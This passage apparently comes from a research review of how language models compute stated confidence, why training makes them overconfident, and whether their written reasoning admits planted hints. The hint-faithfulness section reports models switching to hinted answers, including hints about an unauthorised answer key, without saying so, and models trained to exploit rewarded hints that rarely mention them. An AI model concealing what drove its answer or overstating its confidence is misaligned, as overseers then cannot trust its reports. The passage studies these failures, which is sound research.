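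Finally, the team blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking it from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

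Information about the answer also reaches the rating by routes other than the line break. With the longer prompt, hiding the answer from all later positions changed 70% of the ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break could read the answer. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping worked as in Gemma, but ablating the line break had no effect, probably because the written reasoning held the same information.

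The experiments show that Gemma evaluates its answer before it reads the request for a rating, but they don't show that it does this every time it answers a question. The team recorded activations while Gemma reread its answer, after telling it in an opening line that it would see a question and an answer it had given before. That line may itself have prompted some checking.

### More than token probabilities, but not more accurate

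The team tested whether the stored value was a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six such summaries, including the average, the lowest and the first token's probability, together explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, and the line-break activations explained far more on top of that. Steering, patching or ablating the activation that produces the answer's first token left the ratings unchanged. The team concludes that Gemma rates how well the answer fits the question, using more than the signal that selected the answer.

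Despite the additional information, the ratings were slightly worse than the average token log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model received its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between predicting the decision and predicting correctness.

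This alone doesn't prove much, because if a model withheld every answer rated below some threshold, the ratings would predict its decisions very well even if they were only noisy estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. In the four non-reasoning models, what remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

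Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. Just after the answer, before the model had read anything about withholding it, a probe predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the model would later withhold the answer. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66, and the directions for withholding and correctness were nearly unrelated. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer.

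Kumaran calls the underlying state *commit-readiness*. The argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness. This is plausible for the non-reasoning models but less so for the reasoning models, whose ratings separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

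In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked why models' confidence ratings don't follow their accuracy if their activations contain information about it. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and measured each model's accuracy on a question over 50 attempts. They then trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model started to answer. In the base version of Qwen, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80.

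A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. For this probe, the prompt asked the model only to rate its chance of solving a problem, not to solve it.

The weights of each probe form a direction in the space of activations, and the *cosine* measures how far two directions agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the square roots of a · a and b · b. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Pushing an activation along the accuracy direction would therefore barely change the confidence probe's output.

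In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular, so a cosine near 0 is not very remarkable. Perpendicular directions can also carry related information. For example, north and east are perpendicular, but along a road that runs north-east, a town further north is also further east.

To test this further, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and a confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. But the most strongly correlated combinations of accuracy and confidence directions had correlations of 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers and 0.40 in one. The two signals are largely separate but weakly related, which fits the behavioural finding that stated confidence is a poor but not useless guide to accuracy.

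They also found that the relation depends on the prompt. For this comparison, they computed each direction as a difference between averages instead of using probe weights. One direction ran from questions with low stated confidence to those with high stated confidence, and the other from questions the model usually got wrong to those it usually got right. The cosine between these directions rose to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating and fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution.

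Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that activations reflecting the effort of solving a hard problem raise stated confidence. But their prompt puts the rating before the solution, and they took their activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate the rating. The experiment shows that asking for both tasks changes how the two directions relate, but it doesn't show whether working through a problem has the same effect.

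### Correcting the rating by steering

Miao and Ungar then used the two signals to correct the ratings in two stages. In the first, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly, then applied a correction fitted on separate questions to make the estimate well calibrated. This adjusted estimate becomes the target.

In the second stage, the researchers prompt the model for a rating only and steer it towards the target. They had already recorded the average rating at steering strengths between −2 and +2, so they could look up the strength they needed. On mathematics problems, for example, Qwen's average rating was 66% without steering, 48.6% at a strength of −0.25 and 35.7% at −0.5. To get a rating of 40%, they would choose a strength between −0.25 and −0.5.

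On these problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. Steering the rating does not affect the solution, because the model solves the problem in a separate run. When Miao and Ungar steered a model that solved the problem and gave the rating in the same run, its accuracy dropped.

The researchers conclude that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The correction is weaker evidence for this than it appears. They trained the probe on correctness labels and chose the steering strength for each question. The second stage would push ratings towards any target, including a random one. Its success shows that the confidence direction controls the rating, but not that the model had its own estimate of accuracy and failed to report it.

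The steering direction may also reflect tone more than self-assessment. Miao and Ungar obtained it by comparing the model's activations on the same questions with different notes, such as one telling it that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. The difference may largely reflect whether the model was following an instruction to sound doubtful.

### Components that inflate the rating

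In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a model that produce high confidence ratings after wrong answers. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99.

The method, *truth injection*, replaces a model's wrong answer with the correct one and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. For example, when a model called Henry Feilden an architect, the researchers changed "architect" to "politician". They then had the model rate its confidence in the new answer as if it had given that answer itself. For the main analysis, they kept only the cases in which the change sharply reduced confidence. The likely sources of the inflated confidence were the components whose activations differed most between the two versions and whose differences most affected the rating.

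Researchers measured the model's confidence before it wrote a number by subtracting the average logit of tokens that begin low ratings, such as 10 and 20, from the average for tokens that begin high ratings, such as 85 and 90. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections between components reproduced more than 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings on two of the datasets. The most important components were mostly MLPs in the last third of the network, and eight of the top ten were the same on all three sets of questions.

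The researchers then averaged the change that truth injection caused in these ten components and subtracted a fraction of it whenever the model gave a rating. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, a strength of 0.5 cut Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, while a strength of 0.8 cut it only to 0.170. Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020 at its best setting. The gains were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where Qwen's ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188.

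Lowering almost all of an overconfident model's ratings can cut ECE without making the ratings better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy without using activations, reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. Zhao and colleagues present their own improvement in ECE as further evidence that the components they found help cause overconfidence. They don't claim to beat methods like Platt scaling.

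A control experiment changes what truth injection seems to show. The researchers replaced "architect" with three other answers and measured the average effect of each kind of replacement in Qwen:

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
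| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was true, false or absurd. The components supported the answer the model had chosen, largely regardless of whether it was right. This fits well with Kumaran's idea of commit-readiness.

The result applies only to the cases the researchers selected. In other cases, the correct answer raised the model's confidence, and the ten components most important for this increase included none of the original ten. The models may therefore have a separate mechanism that responds to correct answers at least some of the time.

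### A default of certainty

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) studies what lowers a model's confidence, using short logic stories with Qwen3-4B. One story places a pencil in a red, white or blue box, then rules out the white one. Asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it might be. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should say that it is.

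Qwen3-4B was always right when the story determined the answer. When the story left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when completing a sentence, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when rating its confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers analysed the model with *transcoders*, which replace its MLPs and reproduce their output using only a few active units, or features, at a time. People can often recognise what a feature responds to. A few features were active mainly in uncertain stories and pushed the model towards "might" and "could". There was no comparable group for certainty, which came from a large set of features active in both kinds of story.

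Suppressing 20 uncertainty features reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%, but suppressing 20 certainty features had no effect on correct statements of certainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model asserts things by default and hedges only when the uncertainty features override this. The uncertainty features were less active than usual when the model made a wrong assertion, and strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 such errors.

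The same intervention turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know", but it corrected only one of 241 numerical ratings. In those cases the model already gave the top rating a probability of about 0.95, and the features could not shift it. A model may therefore express uncertainty in words and still give its answer the top confidence rating.

It is unclear how far this result extends. The researchers strengthened the features only where they knew the model had been wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same change would make it hedge when it should be confident. The uncertainty also came from a missing clue in the story, and a model may process uncertainty differently when it can only partly recall a date.

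### Rich self-evaluation or detached signal?

The DeepMind team describes stated confidence as the product of "automatic, sophisticated self-evaluation", but Miao and Ungar describe it as nearly independent of the accuracy signal in the same activations. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

| | *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | Miao and Ungar | Zhao and colleagues |
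|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 27B | Three models with 7–8 billion parameters | Two models with 3 billion parameters |
| What the model rates | An answer it has already given | Its chance of solving a problem it has not yet attempted | An answer it has given, or a substitute |
| What the researchers compare | High-rated and low-rated answers | Directions for accuracy and for stated confidence | The model's own answer and a replacement |
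| Main finding | The model stores an evaluation and uses it for the rating | The two directions are nearly perpendicular | A few components support the chosen answer, right or wrong |

The most important difference is probably when the model makes its rating. Gemma's stored evaluation appears just after an answer. In Miao and Ungar's main comparison, the model had no answer to evaluate, so it could only judge the problem. Their findings about geometry also come from a base model, while Gemma had been through post-training.

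Measured calibration also depends on the questions and the rating scale. The DeepMind team and Zhao and colleagues both tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B. Its ECE was 0.06 with ten verbal ratings on TriviaQA and 0.647 with numbers from 0 to 99 on PopQA. Because the same model can look well calibrated in one study and very overconfident in another, no single figure is enough to judge how well its ratings reflect what it computes.

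The two accounts are also compatible in principle. The DeepMind team showed that an internal evaluation influences the rating, but that evaluation could be inaccurate. The rating could therefore still make little use of information that predicts accuracy, as Miao and Ungar showed. Kumaran's follow-up supports this reading, because it found the same separation between the rating and that information in a model that had clearly evaluated its answer after writing it. However, none of these studies ran both kinds of test on the same model with the same prompt and questions.

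In some models, stated confidence reflects what the model computes but is badly scaled. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. A probe and the model's stated probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093, mainly because the model overstated high probabilities. Forecasts it rated about 93% likely came true 70% of the time. Rescaling the stated probabilities would correct this without using any information hidden in the model. In GLM-4.5-Air, a general model without this training, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.783 compared with 0.691.

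### Does the model know what a probe can read?

Miao and Ungar write that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong. The quotation marks are theirs, and they are needed because a correctness probe learns from labelled answers. Suppose a model often fails on questions about minor politicians. Its activations will show that a question is about a minor politician, and the probe will learn from the labels that such questions predict failure. The probe can then predict the model's errors even if the model represents only the topic and not its link to failure.

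*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, when models recall facts, a baseline that uses only the prompt accounts for much of what probes detect in early layers. Some of the models' apparent self-knowledge is therefore information about which questions are hard.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In Gemma 3, the DeepMind team could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the token right after the line break, but steering, patching and swapping there had no effect on the rating. If they had relied on probes, they might have concluded that the model stored its evaluation there too.

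Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, studied a similar signal using a probe that predicted whether a model would solve a problem. The probe was 70% to 75% accurate on problems matched for length and topic. They then steered the model's activations along the probe's direction. On hard mathematics problems, this raised the predicted chance of success from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model still solved 8.4% of them. They conclude that the model's "belief" about whether it can solve a problem plays no part in solving it.

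The experiment proves less than that. Adding a probe's own weights to an activation raises the probe's output by arithmetic, whether or not the model uses that direction. And even if the model's confidence did rise, that wouldn't give it a proof it was missing. An estimate of success might affect whether the model hedges, checks its work or declines to answer, but the experiment measured only whether it got the problem right.

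Miao and Ungar steered the confidence direction, so their experiment can't distinguish a model that fails to report its estimate from one that never made an estimate. A better test would steer or ablate the accuracy direction and check whether stated confidence changes.

The difference matters for the question of dishonesty, because a model that never made an estimate isn't contradicting one when it writes "95% sure".

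## Why does training make models sound surer than they are?

Zhao and colleagues found components that raise a model's confidence rating whether or not its answer is right. Nobody designed those components, so training must have produced them. Training can do this without any intent to mislead, because common ways of training and testing models reward guessing and confident wording.

### Guessing pays when "I don't know" scores zero

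In an exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers, a student who doesn't know the answer should guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models are in the same position. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess is worth on average

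0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points

Since "I don't know" is worth 0, guessing pays at any chance above zero. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess is worth

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points

and the model does better to abstain. In general, with a penalty L and a chance p of being right, a guess is worth p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is above L ÷ (1 + L). A penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile only above 75%, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%.

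Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

The errors begin in pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, and a model can learn them only by seeing them often enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in those cases, but the benchmarks discourage this.

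Accuracy benchmarks encourage guessing even when no one trains a model on them directly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that developers use the scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But it answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

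They also gave SimpleQA to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. This time, they included the scoring rule with each question. The models abstained more often when the rule favoured abstaining, but not often enough. With rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

One simple safeguard was to have the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This lowered scores under ordinary accuracy grading, because it also discarded some right answers, but raised them when the questions included a stated penalty for errors.

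### Does rewarding accuracy also reward certainty?

The grading argument explains guessing better than it explains sounding certain. A model could answer "15 June, but I'm only 20% sure", and a grader that checks only the date would still give it the point.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, make this precise. Suppose a training method pays f(c) for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

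p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

When only correctness counts, the reward for a right answer, f, is 1 and the reward for a wrong answer, g, is 0, whatever confidence the model states. The expected reward is then p, the probability that the answer is right, and overstating confidence neither raises nor lowers it.

In practice, stated confidence can still drift upwards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. One version of the training rewarded only right answers and never asked for a confidence rating. When the researchers asked for ratings afterwards, the model was 63.0% accurate, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would get the same scores, since its ECE and Brier score would both equal its error rate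 (1 − 0.63 = 0.37).

On six other sets of questions, the model was right 53.9% of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.46, which again matches constant certainty. Before training, its accuracy on these sets was almost the same and its ECE was 0.40. The model was already overconfident, and training for accuracy removed most of the doubt it still expressed.

### Reward models give confident answers higher scores

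RLHF can reward certainty more directly. An early sign came in 2023, when OpenAI published plots showing that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. The plots don't cover stated confidence, though.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two pairs of models, each with one model trained with RLHF or a related method and one from before that training. The models rated their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions from 0 to 10. The models from before the training used a fairly wide range of ratings, while those from after it gave mostly high ratings.

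Leng and colleagues looked for a cause in reward models, which stand in for human raters during RLHF. They took pairs of answers from a standard test set, in which one answer is better than the other, and added a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the same answer appeared with both ratings, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version above the other. This is reasonable for good answers, but they did the same for bad ones, where high confidence should have lowered the score. When the bad answer had the high rating and the good answer the low one, the reward models chose the bad answer much more often than before.

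Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on good answers and the reverse on bad ones. With this reward model, RLHF produced better-calibrated models. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B's ECE was 6.44 percentage points lower than after standard RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. A control model trained on the same prompts with the original reward model ended up worse calibrated, which is good evidence that how confidence is scored affects the confidence a model learns to state.

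They also tried leaving the reward model alone and correcting its scores during training:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores one point above average, and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below. This adjustment also improved calibration, although it ties confidence to the reward model's score rather than to whether the answer is true.

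The evidence that human raters favour confidence is more indirect. Leng and colleagues tested reward models, not the people whose choices trained them. They note that preference datasets generally contain no explicit confidence ratings, so few raters can have judged a line such as "Confidence: 9". The reward models may have learned a preference for assured wording from raters and applied it to these numbers, or they may have learned from ordinary text that people who express doubt are more often wrong.

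Standard RLHF also worsened calibration when none of the training prompts included a request for a confidence rating. The reward model had no ratings to score in those runs, so the overconfidence must have come from something else it rewarded, perhaps an assured tone.

### Can a supervisor who sees only text train honesty?

A rater usually sees a finished answer and has limited time to check it. Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that no training based on such judgements can reliably produce honesty. They prove two theorems, but both depend heavily on the paper's assumptions.

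Suppose a model's output depends only on the question, and a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and in another there is no such researcher. Mason and Anand define an honest model as one that answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world and abstains with at least that probability in the second. But the question is the same in both worlds, so the model's output probabilities are too. The probabilities of answering correctly and abstaining would then add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so the model can't meet both conditions.

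The arithmetic is correct, but this theorem isn't about supervision. It also assumes that the same model exists in both worlds, whereas a real model learns from text written in its own world, and that text would probably mention the study if it were well known. The theorem does apply to facts that the training text gives no evidence about. For those facts, the model could say "I don't know" in both worlds. Most people would consider that honest, but the definition counts it as a failure wherever the question has an answer.

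The second theorem is closer to RLHF. It lets the model read documents that differ between the two worlds, so the model could in principle behave differently in each. But the supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking. If a plausible answer would take more checking than that, the supervisor sees the same text in both worlds and gives the same reward. The reward then can't train the model to give that answer where it is true and abstain where it is false.

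For a single answer that nobody can check, this is hard to dispute. The wider conclusion needs more assumptions:

- Mason and Anand assume that a training update depends only on what the supervisor observes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it also depends on what the model read and computed, so equal rewards don't guarantee equal updates. Their computer-checked proof shows that the updates are equal under this assumption, but they argue only informally that the model therefore can't learn to be honest.
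- They consider uncheckable answers separately from all others. A model might learn to express doubt on questions with known answers and carry the habit over to the rest.
- They restrict their claim to supervision of a system already in use, and leave out training on examples that people have checked in advance. That restriction excludes much of what developers could do to train honesty.

The obstacle in this theorem is the effort needed to check answers, not the fact that the supervisor sees only text. A supervisor who sees only text but has an answer key can still reward a model for admitting doubt. When nobody can check an answer, the reward doesn't directly favor truthfulness, and it favors sounding sure if the supervisor likes confident wording.

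Mason and Anand also asked models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) how confident they were in their answers. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so wrong answers usually came with higher stated confidence than right ones. Confidence was highest for plausible inventions, such as descriptions of a syndrome that doesn't exist.

Other studies don't show this reversal. Gemma 3 27B's ratings of its trivia answers, for example, had an AUROC of 0.71. Much of the difference may come from the questions, because Mason and Anand asked about invented people and events, and about true facts that sound unlikely. They also give few details of how they collected the ratings. Their result therefore shows that stated confidence can be worse than useless on trick questions, but not that it usually is. They report the same reversal in base models, so post-training can't be its only cause.

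As a remedy, they propose giving supervisors the *entropy* of the model's token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. In a separate test with 200 questions per model, they simulated a supervisor who could check 30% of the answers and replace false ones with an abstention. Without any checks, accuracy was 75.8%. Choosing which answers to check by entropy raised it to 90.2%, only slightly more than the 87.6% reached by choosing them by answer length.

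### Making truthful confidence pay

When the correct answers are available, a training reward can penalize overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.36 if its stated confidence is 95% and 0.24 if its stated confidence is 60%. For any chance p of being right and stated confidence c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c equals p, so the expected score is best when the stated confidence matches the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

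Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A model can give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and get a perfect score of 0, which beats the 0.24 it would get by trying and being truthful. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its true chance p of being right now earns an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². That is always more than the 0 it would get for a deliberate error, and it rises with accuracy.

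If the Brier penalty counts double relative to the reward for correctness, a model with a 20% chance of being right expects a score of 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to answer some questions wrongly under badly designed rewards, while rewards that meet their conditions resist this. Some of the rewards that meet the conditions penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence, and models trained with them tended to be more overconfident than those trained with the others.

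*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the reward Damani and colleagues use is closely related to the grading argument. Rescale the exam so that, at a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one costs t and abstaining earns 0. A model that states confidence c answers whenever t is at most c. Adding up its score over all thresholds gives

∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2

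Twice this is 2cy − c², which equals y − (c − y)² because y is either 0 or 1. So rewarding truthful confidence this way is equivalent to giving the model the same exam with every possible penalty for guessing.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B was 62.1% accurate on HotpotQA, almost as accurate as the model trained only for accuracy. Its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. On the six other sets, its ECE was 0.21, about half that of the untrained model. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to questions unlike those in training, a case that Mason and Anand's second theorem doesn't cover. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, the reward encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it. Outside HotpotQA, the model still gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

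The new reward improved calibration more than asking the model to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues asked the accuracy-trained model to analyse its doubts before rating its answer, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

The experiment also suggests that a habit learned in training can keep a model's stated confidence from reflecting available information. In the accuracy-trained model, the average probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, while stated confidence did no better than chance. Training with the new reward brought stated confidence close to 0.72. The model need not have learned to observe itself to achieve this, since a separate classifier given only the question and the accuracy-trained model's written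 solution reached 0.66. Much of the information in the new confidence ratings may therefore be available from the text.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own success rate

Another approach is to train a model to imitate examples of suitable confidence ratings. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, after publicly registering the method and success criteria. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers, and its ratings distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. Signals inside the model did better, with 0.701 for the entropy of its first answer token and 0.837 for a linear probe on a middle layer.

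Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times. The number of right answers determined the confidence rating the model would be trained to give, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The registered plan was to keep only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers.

The plan failed, and under the registered rules the study should have stopped there. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low ratings, so almost every remaining example taught the model to state high confidence. Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions:

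| Version of Gemma 3 4B | AUROC of stated confidence | Near-maximum ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.554 | 97.7% | 57.2% |
| Registered plan | 0.509 | 98.4% | 49.6% |
| All 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.8% | 49.7% |

In a control run, Cacioli shuffled the ratings among the questions, and the AUROC was 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on matching ratings to questions, not just on practice with the format.

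The change only partly fixed the problem. The model now rates nearly every answer either 5% or 95%, but answers rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, so the training changed the answers as well as the ratings. Cacioli presents the result as exploratory because it came from a change made after the registered test had failed, and from a single training run on one small model.

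Despite the study's title, the ratings counted right answers against an answer key rather than measuring how consistent the model was. The training therefore aimed at calibration rather than faithful confidence. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, it was trained to state 5% confidence, even though its own samples agreed completely.

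## Does a model's written reasoning mention what changed its answer?

Written reasoning seems to offer more than a confidence rating because it appears to show why a model chose its answer. To check whether the stated reasons are the real ones, a researcher has to know at least one factor that influenced the answer, and the simplest way to know one is to introduce it deliberately.

### The planted hint

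The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is a faithfulness rate:

rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

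Suppose a model answers B to an anatomy question, but answers C when the prompt mentions that a professor favours C. If its reasoning discusses only anatomy, it has probably left out what changed the answer. A few switches would have happened without the hint, since models don't always give the same answer twice. Counting these cases underestimates how often models mention a hint that did change their answer.

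Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert, and found that these changed the models' answers but rarely appeared in the reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is chain of thought, or written reasoning) explains that if a question affected the answer only through the reasoning, similar reasoning should lead to the same answer. When the answer changes and the reasoning doesn't, something in the prompt must have affected the answer without going through the reasoning.

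In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested whether two reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For a more troubling group of hints, including one that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% and 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. Anthropic also trained models on tasks that rewarded the wrong, hinted answer. The models learned to give that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

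### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint given in words changed the model's answer to the hinted one.

Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. Models that typically reasoned at greater length didn't consistently acknowledge the hint less often.

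DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and the judges may have applied different standards. Anthropic also included some correct hints. A model given a correct hint can often find a sound argument for the answer, which may make it less likely to mention the hint.

A second way of scoring the same reasoning gave quite different results. It first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other language models then judged the cases without a match.

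| Hint | What the prompt claims | Acknowledged, by Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grading key expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
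| Unauthorised access | This answer comes from a key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined these disagreements. For the professor hint, the phrase search and its judges classified 883 cases as faithful that Sonnet classified as unfaithful, and the reverse happened in only 2 cases. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether reasoning counts as faithful if it only mentions the professor, or must also present the professor's view as a reason for the answer. The choice of method also changes how models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first at 98.9% by one method and seventh at 68.3% by the other.

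Young didn't compare either method with human labels, so neither is a gold standard. Which one is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. A reader who sees the professor's opinion in the reasoning can at least discount that opinion, even if the model then argues as though it had reached the answer independently.

### How many attempts should count?

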